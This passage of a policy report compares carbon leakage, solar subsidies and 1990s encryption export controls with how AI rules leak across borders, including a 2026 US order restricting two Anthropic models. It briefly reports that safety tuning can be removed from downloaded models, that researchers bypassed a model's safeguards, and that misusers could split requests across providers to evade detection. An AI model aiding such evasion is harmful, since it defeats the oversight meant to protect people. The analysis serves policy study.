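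An earlier review by Branger and Quirion (2014), which Cameron and Baudry cite, supports the general pattern. It put leakage at 5 to 25% and found that leakage was 12 percentage points lower when most industrialised countries and China acted together than when Europe acted alone.

These results all describe how modellers' estimates change with their assumptions. Nobody has measured leakage as a real coalition grew from 10% to 50% of world emissions. About 46% of the unexplained variation in the regression came from differences between studies. Earlier reviews also found that models of the whole economy gave higher leakage rates, whereas Chen and colleagues found that they gave lower ones. In *A Model of the Model*, Karney, Fullerton and Baylis (2025) note that large models of this kind are hard to interpret because they have so many interacting parts. They use simpler models to explain the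 results and identify seven economic determinants of leakage.

### What happened after carbon pricing began

The measurement studies cover narrower questions, such as whether imports rose or companies opened more subsidiaries abroad. Chen and colleagues pooled the results in four groups. A positive number suggests leakage, and a range that includes zero means there may have been no effect.

| What might have moved | Studies | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) |
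|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |
| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | 0.22 (−0.03 to 0.46) |
| Emissions within the same company | 4 | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Investment | 4 | 1.07 (0.54 to 1.59) |

These numbers show where researchers have found an effect, but they are not leakage rates, and their units differ too much to compare their sizes. Companies shifted investment away from places with a carbon price, but researchers found no clear sign that trade in goods changed. Companies in the Chinese pilot schemes moved emissions to sister companies outside them, but researchers found no significant shift of this kind within multinational companies under the EU system. In Japan, companies covered by the Tokyo and Saitama schemes cut emissions even at sites the schemes did not cover, which is negative leakage.

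Carbon pricing had little effect on trade in Europe because the price was low for years and most companies didn't have to pay it. From 2005 to 2007, governments gave away 95% of the allowances. They also overestimated how many their industries would need, handing out an average of 2.2 billion tonnes' worth a year when emissions in 2005 were about 2 billion tonnes. From 2008 to 2012, 90% were still free. Companies also met some of their obligations with more than a billion tonnes' worth of credits from projects in developing countries, and the financial crisis reduced demand for allowances.

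In theory, a company that receives free allowances still has a reason to cut emissions, because it can sell any it doesn't use. But free allowances greatly reduce its total carbon bill, and therefore its reason to move abroad. Later studies may find more leakage as prices rise and governments auction more allowances. In *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing*, Teusch, D’Arcangelo and colleagues (2024) also caution that earlier findings of little leakage came from a period of low prices.

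Low prices can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese pilot schemes had an average price of only about $5 a tonne and companies still moved investment within three years. Some of it went to other parts of China, which is presumably easier than moving it abroad. Studies of Italian and German companies also found that some investment moved, but the effect was fairly small, and stronger in industries that need less capital and can move more easily. A steelworks that has already cost billions is likely to stay where it is, but its owner can build the next one in a different country. For the same reason, a rule on AI might affect where companies put new data centres before it moved any existing ones.

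Electricity is the main case where models and measurements agree. When a group of north-eastern US states put a price on emissions from their power plants, plants in neighbouring states generated more. Much of the extra power came from gas, which emits less than coal, but coal plants outside the group also generated slightly more. For California's system, leakage is 45% in one model. Electricity is the same product whoever generates it, and existing lines carry it across state borders, so the usual limits on the competition channel are weak.

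The methods also measure different kinds of leakage. Researchers who compare companies inside and outside a trading system cannot detect a fall in the world price of fuel, because it affects both groups, so finding no leakage this way doesn't contradict the models that put most leakage in the fuel channel. Many modellers assume that factories and machinery cannot move between countries, and so miss the investment leakage that researchers have measured.

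Other research has estimated leakage rates from historical data. The think tank IISD (2024) cites two studies that found 25 and 13 tonnes of extra emissions abroad for every 100 tonnes cut at home. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, an OECD study of cement and steel in 140 countries, also finds leakage of about 13% through trade.

*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD paper by Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, gives the most detailed of these estimates, with a leakage rate for each of 14 manufacturing industries in each of 49 countries, based on data from 2000 to 2020. The median rate was only about 3%, but the average was 14% because some rates were far higher. Small countries that trade a lot and industries with high emissions, such as basic metals, had the most leakage. A country considering acting alone therefore learns more from the rates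 for its own industries than from any average.

The type of policy mattered too. Carbon taxes and trading systems led countries to import more goods and raised the carbon intensity of those imports (the carbon emitted per unit of goods). Government support for cleaner technology lowered the carbon intensity of imports, as did policies such as regulatory standards. This doesn't prove technology support causes negative leakage overall, because leakage also depends on how much a country imports. A plausible reason for the difference is that technology support helps domestic producers change their methods without raising their costs, so their customers have less reason to switch to dirtier foreign suppliers.

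### How solar panels became cheap

Solar power is the best-known case in which one country's climate policy helped others cut emissions. Other countries had contributed to it before the German policy that usually gets the credit. *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (Nemet, 2019), which draws on interviews with 75 people in 18 countries, describes how different countries contributed in turn. An American corporate laboratory produced a commercially usable solar cell in 1954, and the US government paid for research and bought panels in the 1970s. Japanese electronics companies found small markets for solar cells in the 1980s, and in 1994 Japan launched the first major subsidy programme for rooftop panels.

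In 2000, Germany adopted a generous feed-in tariff, which guarantees owners of solar panels a price for their electricity over many years. The tariff quadrupled the market for panels, and German companies developed equipment that automated panel manufacturing. Chinese entrepreneurs, almost all of whom had trained in Australia, then built much larger factories, and from 2013 China was also the biggest market. According to the research group MacroPolo, the policy idea spread between countries as well as the technology.

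A larger market lowers costs because factories can be bigger, workers and engineers gain experience, and an improvement pays for itself sooner when the manufacturer can use it on more panels. Manufacturers sell worldwide, so buyers in countries without a subsidy also pay less.

Gerarden (2022) estimated the size of this effect in *Demanding Innovation*, using sales from 2010 to 2015, when the average price of a panel fell by 75%. The study models competition between 15 manufacturers that made about 70% of conventional panels. In the model, each company decides whether to invest in making its panels convert more sunlight into electricity, which reduces the material needed for a given output. Companies invest more often if they expect more demand.

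Gerarden then simulated removing the subsidies for buyers in every country. With manufacturing costs held at their actual level, buyers would have installed 51% less solar capacity. The reduction was 78% when Gerarden also accounted for manufacturers innovating less. A separate simulation removed only the German subsidies. By encouraging innovation, these subsidies had increased solar installations, and 86% of that additional capacity was outside Germany.

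The 86% is a share, so it doesn't show how large the additional capacity was. It also leaves out the panels that Germans bought simply because of the subsidy. The 78% depends on a bold assumption. Better conversion of sunlight explained only 3 to 32% of the fall in production costs, and Gerarden assumed that subsidies had reduced all other costs in the same proportion. Taking innovation into account more than doubles the estimated economic benefits of the subsidies under that assumption, but raises them by only about 4% without it. The evidence that benefits crossed borders is therefore stronger than the evidence on how large they were.

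Germany also paid more than it had to. Von Ditfurth and Rausch (2025), in *How Cost-Effective Were Subsidies for Solar Energy in Germany?*, found that homeowners and landlords gave little weight to income they would receive years later. This made a long-term tariff an expensive way to persuade them to buy panels.

The German tariff was also a subsidy, while most of the AI rules under discussion are restrictions. Other countries bought solar panels because they wanted cheap electricity, whatever they thought about climate policy. A method for making AI safer could spread the same way if it also made systems more reliable or cheaper to run. Foreign developers would have much less reason to copy a test that mainly delays a release.

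### The case for crediting China

Some people think Chinese industrial policy deserves more of the credit. *Renewable Futures and Industrial Legacies* dates large-scale production of solar panels to the early 2000s, after China joined the World Trade Organization and manufacturing moved quickly to Asia. Chinese companies, helped by government subsidies, made about two-thirds of the world's panels between 2010 and 2015. The state also gave manufacturers large lines of credit after 2009 and introduced its own feed-in tariff in 2011. Prices kept falling after Germany cut its tariff and German sales dropped.

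Gerarden's results are consistent with this view. If better conversion of sunlight explains at most a third of the fall in costs, larger factories, cheaper silicon and Chinese subsidies could explain much of the rest. Gerarden could not observe those subsidies directly and left their effect for others to study, so these estimates cannot show how much German and Chinese policy each contributed.

The two explanations also depend on each other. Chinese manufacturers found many of their early customers in Germany and equipped their factories with machines from Europe, the United States and Japan. Without Chinese factories, German buyers would probably have paid more for fewer panels, and the rest of the world would have waited longer for cheap ones. Even if China deserved all the credit, one government's policy would still have lowered costs everywhere, although that policy aimed to build an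 export industry.

China's expansion may also have slowed innovation in the industry, a possibility that ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) weighs against the benefits of cheap panels. Low prices can drive companies out of business before their better designs are ready to sell. If that happened, countries that did nothing got cheap panels sooner but may have to wait longer for better ones.

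## Why software crosses borders more easily than physical goods

Heavy industry moves slowly, so carbon leakage through new foreign factories takes years. A developer can send a program to another country in minutes.

### Steel, chips and weights

The table compares a tonne of steel, an AI chip and the file of weights that makes up a model.

| | Tonne of steel | AI chip | File of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
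| Cost of one more | Ore, energy and time in a mill | Materials and time in one of the world's most advanced factories | Almost nothing |
| Transport | Ship, train or lorry | A parcel or a suitcase | An internet connection |
| Inspection at a border | Likely, and steel is hard to hide | Possible, but a chip is easy to hide | Practically none |
| Recall | Authorities can find and seize it | Authorities can seize it if they find it | Impossible in practice once other people have copies |
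| Continuing supplier | Only for more steel | For replacements and software support | None |

If a rule makes one country produce less steel, foreign mills need spare capacity or a new plant to replace the lost output, and each extra tonne costs them money. The leakage rate therefore depends on how much more they can produce. A single foreign release of a program can serve every customer at once, so capacity hardly matters for software. The leakage rate depends instead on whether a substitute exists and how many people switch to it.

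Suppose a rule makes domestic developers remove a function from a program with 1,000 users. If no foreign program offers that function, leakage is zero. If one does, leakage is the share of the 1,000 users who switch to it, so 50 people switching is 5% and 900 is 90%. Leakage can exceed 100% if the foreign program is free and attracts people who never used the original. It can also jump within weeks of someone abroad publishing a good substitute.

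The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study of encryption requested by the US Congress, also argues that software is harder to control than hardware. Officials can control encryption hardware in much the same way as weapons. But a floppy disk containing an encryption program looks like any other disk, and people can also send the program over a telephone line. Once one copy reaches a foreign country, people can make any number of perfect copies from it. The Council added that the hostile states whose messages American intelligence most wants to read are also the most likely to pirate software.

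### Hosted and downloaded models

Weights have these properties only once outsiders have the file. The provider of a hosted model keeps the file, so customers continue to depend on a supplier that can cut them off, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Providers can also limit access by location. Lohn (2026) reports in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that American AI companies already block their services in China, and that the Chinese authorities block them too.

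These limits are imperfect because customers can disguise their location and competitors can train their own models on the answers they receive (distillation). *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) adds that someone planning to misuse AI could spread their requests across American and Chinese providers to avoid detection.

Someone who has downloaded a model can usually give it some further training so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, but they still need hardware to run it. A small model runs on a laptop, but the largest open-weight models need a server with several specialised chips, and serving millions of people requires data centres. One release can therefore meet demand everywhere only if there are enough chips. A shortage of chips limits mass use much more than it limits a criminal, who may need only one rented server for a few days.

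### American export controls on encryption

In the 1990s, the United States tried to slow the spread of encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and each extra binary digit (bit) doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try.

American law classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it, though they could sell encryption of any strength at home. In 1992 the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, agreed on a faster export procedure with the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security. Companies could then easily export mass-market programs that used approved methods and keys of no more than 40 bits. Banks and the foreign branches of American companies could generally get stronger products. The National Research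 Council found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 computer. The computer tried about 830,000 keys a second, so it would have needed 15 days to try them all. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many values, and the same computer would have needed about 2,750 years to try every one.

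Even encryption this weak caused problems for the NSA if enough people used it. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that an interception system has a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth recording. If only a few messages are encrypted, the system can flag them as interesting for that reason alone, but if many are, it cannot sort them and runs out of storage.

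### PGP and the Bernstein case

In the early 1990s Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). It combined several well-known techniques and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. After PGP appeared on the internet, a federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without giving a reason.

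MIT Press published PGP's source code, the form of a program that people write and read, as a book. It chose a typeface that let scanners easily turn the text back into a computer file, and the government did not object. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the State Department in a separate case let a book of encryption code leave the country but refused permission for a disk with the same code. A federal court upheld the refusal because the disk would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to encrypt their messages.

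Daniel Bernstein challenged the US export rules, under which posting code on a website that foreigners could visit counted as an export. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for the source code, an academic paper about the method and a set of instructions in English. It later exempted the paper.

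Bernstein sued and won in the trial court. The government appealed, and the Ninth Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that source code is a form of expression, and that the rules violated the constitutional right to free speech because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion over who could publish. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool, since most people use it to protect their messages rather than to express ideas.

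This victory didn't set a lasting precedent. The court withdrew its opinion a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The Commerce Department then told Bernstein that he could post Snuffle online. In April 2000 another appeals court ruled that source code is protected speech, but did not decide whether national security could justify the controls.

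Developers who want to publish a model's weights would probably have a weaker claim than those who publish source code. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that programmers read source code to understand a method, and nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Printing the weights as a book would also be impractical, because at 1,000 numbers a page, a model with 100 billion weights would fill 100 million pages.

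### The loosening of 2000

The US government had been loosening its export controls on encryption for several years. In 1996 it moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they agreed to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. In 1998 it dropped that condition. From 14 January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single review, except to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Programmers could put open-source encryption online if they notified the government.

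Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the change. Online commerce needed encryption, and a bill to loosen the controls was advancing in Congress. The government wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security. Open-source software had also made the controls less useful, because foreign programmers could easily add encryption to an American operating system if its code was public.

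The United States had also failed to get other countries to maintain similar limits on encryption exports. In 1998 it persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to limit the exemption for mass-market encryption to keys of up to 64 bits. But each member made its own licensing decisions. European governments then learned more about an American-British surveillance network that many Europeans suspected was being used to spy on their companies, and they came to see encryption as protection. In June 2000 the EU announced that it would end controls on encryption exports between its members and to close partners.

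### Did the controls fail?

The argument that US export controls on encryption failed relies largely on counts of foreign products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of the work.

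Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the 1999 survey and found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Neither team claimed its list was complete, so the true numbers were higher. Schneier and colleagues attribute the lower foreign count in 2016 to the internet, which had made it easy to get a product from anywhere. They conclude from the 1999 survey that US export controls did nothing to reduce the worldwide availability of encryption but put American companies at a disadvantage.

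The German company Brokat, founded in 1994, is an example of that disadvantage. It offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market, although encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. Baltimore Technologies, based in London and Dublin, sold software that routed traffic from 40-bit browsers through a program with 128-bit encryption.

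Programmers can also move a project to another country. When the anonymous developers of the encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it in 2014, other programmers continued it as separate projects in France, Germany and Tanzania. Silent Circle, an American company that sold encrypted communications, moved its headquarters to Switzerland the same year.

But the surveys show only what people could have obtained, not how many people used it or how well it worked. When the National Research Council read the brochures and manuals of some foreign products from an earlier survey, it found serious weaknesses. One British product accepted single-character keys, and another product's manual suggested "billbum" as a key for someone called Bill. The Council had no reason to think that comparable American products were safer, and Hoffman and colleagues also judged that foreign and American products were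 similar in quality on average.

Those who argue that the controls worked point to the software most people used. Few people look for a separate encryption program. They use whatever comes with their browser or operating system, which in the 1990s usually came from an American company. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no foreign-made general-purpose software with built-in encryption.

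The export controls even weakened encryption inside the United States. Netscape sold a boxed browser with keys of up to 128 bits, but limited the downloadable version, which far more Americans used, to 40 bits because foreigners could download it too. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption. American customers could install something stronger, but the National Research Council expected many would not. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies didn't want to pay for two versions of a product, so the government could use export rules to influence what Americans bought. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, complained that the controls had been "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of encryption at home and abroad.

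The National Research Council suspected that a lack of interest in security was partly responsible for that low use, since few people used encryption even in the United States, where they could legally buy any kind. This comparison can't separate lack of interest from the effect of the controls, because the controls had also weakened the most convenient American products.

The controls probably delayed strong encryption in mass-market software, perhaps by several years. They did much less to stop people who were determined to have it. Major powers wrote their own, some of it practically unbreakable, and anyone with moderate technical skill could download a program such as PGP. Senior intelligence officials had expected encryption to spread eventually and wanted to slow it down, so the policy partly succeeded by their standard. It also left millions of ordinary users, including Americans,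 with weaker security.

The policy had the most effect on people who didn't much care about encryption. That was useful to an agency that wanted most of the world's messages to remain readable. But a government that wants to stop a few people from using AI to attack a power grid needs a policy that works on those people, who have the strongest reason to look for a foreign model.

### Open-weight models in 2026

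Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, a lead that Lohn says they took from American companies. Lohn estimates that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the leading American ones, and Chan puts the lag at "several months or more". Both estimates date from April 2026 and compare countries, but they are a reasonable guide to the gap between open and hosted models because the best hosted models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese. That gap could be somewhat larger if Chinese companies keep their most capable systems to themselves.

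Chinese open-weight models are widely used. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to models from many companies, they processed less than 2% of the text in late 2024 and had about 61% of usage among the top models by mid-2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads, and Alibaba's Qwen models have become more popular than Meta's Llama, once the standard choice.

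The 61% covers only AI use through OpenRouter. It leaves out people who use a company's own chatbot and companies that buy access directly from the developer. Developers who choose OpenRouter want to compare models and are probably more sensitive to price than most customers. American companies still earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do. Download counts are also an unreliable measure of use, because one person may download a model many times and another may run a single copy for thousands of customers.

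Even so, foreign models reach ordinary users much more easily than foreign encryption did in 1996, when most of it came as separate programs that people had to find and install. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, and Singapore's national model builds on it. A company can often replace the model behind a product without its customers noticing. The habits that kept people on weak American encryption would therefore do less to keep a rule on American models effective, although people used to a particular chatbot might well stay with it.

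If an American rule kept a new capability off the market, a comparable open-weight model would probably appear about six months after the American one would have, given the lag between the two. The rule could lengthen the lag, because Chinese developers learn partly from the outputs of American models. The replacement might also be less safe. Chan reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and others found Chinese models worse at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards.

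### The cost of the first copy

Copying an AI model costs as little as copying encryption software, but creating a frontier model costs far more. The mathematics behind modern encryption was public. According to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key, in a 1976 paper. A capable programmer could turn such papers into a working program on an ordinary computer, as Zimmermann did. Expertise was also international. Hoffman and colleagues counted 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products, and two later American encryption standards came from designers abroad.

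AI researchers also publish many of their methods, and Chinese companies release detailed technical reports with their models. But building a frontier model still takes thousands of chips, large amounts of data and an experienced team. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, and Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. These sums pay for far more than one model, but they show why a doctoral student can't build one the way Bernstein produced Snuffle.

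Governments have an opportunity with open-weight AI models that they never had with encryption, because only a few companies can create such models near the frontier. Each of these companies has offices, staff and data centres that its own government can regulate. If they stopped releasing weights, volunteers could not replace their next models. American law can't bind the Chinese companies, but an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the important developers. A similar agreement on encryption in the 1990s would have had to cover hundreds of companies in dozens of countries, as well as hobbyists.

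The high cost helps only before a release, since a government can't recall weights any more than it could recall PGP. But an old AI model soon falls far behind the frontier, which is another difference from encryption. A well-designed encryption program from 1999 with 128-bit keys would still withstand an attempt to try every key, so people who already had one gained little from later products. Because old AI models lose value relative to newer ones, a country that wants to keep an economic or military lead can benefit from a halt in new releases even though the old models remain available. A halt is much less helpful against a specific danger, because a model that can already help someone make a biological weapon will still be able to do so when better models exist.

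The cost of reaching any given level of capability also falls over time. Chinese developers, who have fewer chips than their American competitors, have worked hard to lower it. Many of their models activate only a small part of the network for each piece of text, and some store the weights in a less precise format that needs less memory. As such methods spread, more companies in more countries will be able to build what only the leaders can build now, so an agreement among only today's leaders will cover a smaller share of the possible sources.

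## What happened when single jurisdictions restricted a digital service

Customers may evade a restriction on a hosted service or switch to another provider. When a restriction begins suddenly in one place, researchers can estimate how people responded by comparing that place with similar ones where nothing changed. Economists call this a natural experiment.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data while it investigated a possible data breach, according to Fortune (2023). It also saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train AI models. ChatGPT went offline in Italy on 1 April and returned on 28 April. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that other AI tools for programmers, such as GitHub Copilot, stayed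 available.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied over 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. To estimate the effect of Italy's ban, they subtracted the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy. Their preferred measure was whether a programmer published a release, a version of a program ready for others to install. Programmers who listed an employer or other organisation had about a 2.4% chance of publishing a release on a given day. The ban lowered that chance by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, in the first two working days, but the study found no significant effect in the next three.

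Italian programmers' total activity on GitHub didn't change significantly, and neither did two broader measures of output, so the drop in releases doesn't mean that they did half as much work for two days. Programmers who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure. Releases are rare, and someone who postpones one by a few days may lose very little.

Kreitmeir and Raschky think the programmers lost time finding ways around the ban. Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, and made more use of Tor, a program for anonymous communication. But the data don't show whether the programmers who delayed their releases were the ones who regained access. Some may have switched to another tool or managed without one.

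*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, also found that searches for VPNs rose, then fell back once ChatGPT returned. It covers only the first week of the ban, to limit the effect of evasion on its estimates. If losing ChatGPT lowers programmers' output by 10%, but 40% of them regain access, average output falls by only 6%. A researcher who sees only the 6% can't tell whether ChatGPT matters less than expected or many people are evading the ban.

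OpenAI met most of the demands of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, within four weeks. The Garante had given the company until 30 April to act on transparency, users' rights and the legal basis for training. OpenAI published more information about its training data and gave people a way to have inaccurate information about them erased. It also gave all European users a form to keep their chats out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The Garante still wanted an age-verification system and a campaign to inform Italians of their rights.

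People in other European countries therefore gained from an order that applied only to Italy. Italy was enforcing an EU-wide data-protection law, so OpenAI could expect similar demands elsewhere. A country with an unusual rule would probably have less influence.

### Age checks on adult websites

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites with a lot of adult content to check that visitors were at least 18. Twenty-five US states had such laws by 2026. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, blocked everyone, including adults, in all but two of those states. Its two biggest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

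Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, measured the response with Google Trends, which shows how often people in a place search for a term. They preregistered the study by publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to report only convenient results. They compared the state with the law to a synthetic control, a weighted mix of states without the law, chosen so that its searches matched that state's until the law took effect.

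Reason, an American magazine, quotes results from one version of *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* After three months, searches for the largest complying site were down 51%, searches for the largest non-complying site were up 48.1%, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%. The abstract of another version gives a 46.6% fall for the complying site and a 34.2% rise for VPNs. The changes are in the same direction in all versions.

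Searches are an imperfect measure of visits, though. Regular visitors may type a site's address without searching for it, while other people search for a site because it is in the news. Someone may also search for a VPN once and then use it for months. Google Trends locates searches by internet connection, so a search through a VPN can appear to come from another state, which makes the fall in the regulated state look larger than it is.

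Searches for the complying site fell by 51% and searches for its competitor rose by 48.1%, but these percentages have different bases, so their ratio of 94% isn't a leakage rate. Suppose people made 1,000 searches for the complying site before the law and 300 for its competitor. Searches for the complying site would fall by 510 and searches for the competitor would rise by 144, which is 28% of the fall. If the competitor had started with 700 searches, the rise would be 337, or 66% of the fall. Google Trends reports relative popularity rather than numbers of searches, and even the actual numbers would give only the leakage of searches.

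Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured browsing time instead, using records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. Software on the users' devices collected these records, which include visits through a VPN and still assign them to the user's home area. The table shows what happened to the time people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, one to two months after the sites blocked access.

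| Where the time went | Minutes per device per week | Out of every 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that ignored the laws | 2.29 | About 50 |
| Stayed on complying sites, probably through VPNs | 1.41 | About 30 |
| Moved from complying sites to sites that ignored the laws | 0.49 | About 10 |
| People no longer spent it on these sites | 0.49 | About 10 |

The leakage rate depends on how evasion is counted. The restrictions covered 2.39 minutes of viewing a week on complying sites. People kept 1.41 of those minutes by evading the restrictions and moved another 0.49 elsewhere. If the aim was to end all that viewing, both count as leakage, and the rate was about 80%. If evasion is instead treated as viewing that was never reduced, time on complying sites fell by only 0.98 minutes, and leakage was the 50% of that time that moved elsewhere.

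Neither rate includes the 2.29 minutes spent on sites that had never complied. The laws didn't increase that time, so it isn't leakage, but it is the main reason total viewing fell by only about 10%. A leakage rate is therefore a poor measure of a rule's overall success unless one also knows how much of the activity the rule covered.

The panel also leaves out private browsing and children, whom the laws were meant to protect. Young adults evaded the restrictions more than people aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers might too. But viewing fell further on computers in homes with children than in those without. Brown and colleagues consider the evidence on minors inconclusive.

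Users can also switch between adult sites unusually easily, because competitors offer much the same thing for free. Companies that have built a product around one AI model have to test a replacement before using it, so their rate of switching could be lower at first and rise over the following months.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered restrictions on foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic had released three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities.

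The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so blocking users by location would not have been enough. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately, and the company cut off Americans as well because it could not check nationality in real time. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have been able to check the nationality of at least its business customers' staff.

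Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. It tested less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that many found the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If so, the order withheld little that attackers could have gained from this technique. It could still have protected against uses of the models that the report didn't cover.

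But Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and the government didn't publish its evidence. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that nobody should assume Anthropic's claims are correct, and notes that it is unclear whether any third party had validated the original findings.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed some trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government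 earlier access to new models and to share information about serious bypasses.

In both Italy and the United States, a provider changed its product to get a restriction lifted. The Italian authority published its conditions in advance, so other companies could see what it expected. The American letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Other developers could therefore learn little from it about avoiding a similar order.

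### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department has often sent American companies private letters requiring a licence for particular exports, such as chip-making equipment for a named Chinese customer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as routine but the breadth of the Anthropic directive as unprecedented. The directive covered foreigners of every nationality, although one of the rules it cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia.

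Whether the department had the power to issue it depends on what a user receives. A developer that sends the weights abroad has probably exported technology, but users of a hosted model receive only answers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department said in official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export unless the user also received the technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power.

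The government's best reply is that a user can extract some of a model's abilities from its answers through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this makes access an export. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a compiled program, but under the same regulations, giving the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export. An answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item, but that would be a reason to control particular answers, and the order covered whole models.

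No court settled the question in this case. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A future order could face the same challenge, so governments that want to restrict hosted models would face less legal risk with a law written for that purpose.

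### Did customers move to other models?

Competitors used the order in their marketing within days. Z.ai promoted its open-weight model GLM-5.2 as free of borders, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three announcements as responses to the order. The order may explain the advertising and perhaps the timing of the announcements, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes far longer than a few days to build.

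*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, tried to measure whether customers moved. It used OpenRouter data and counted tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The table gives each company's share.

| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June (week of the order) | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% |
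| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

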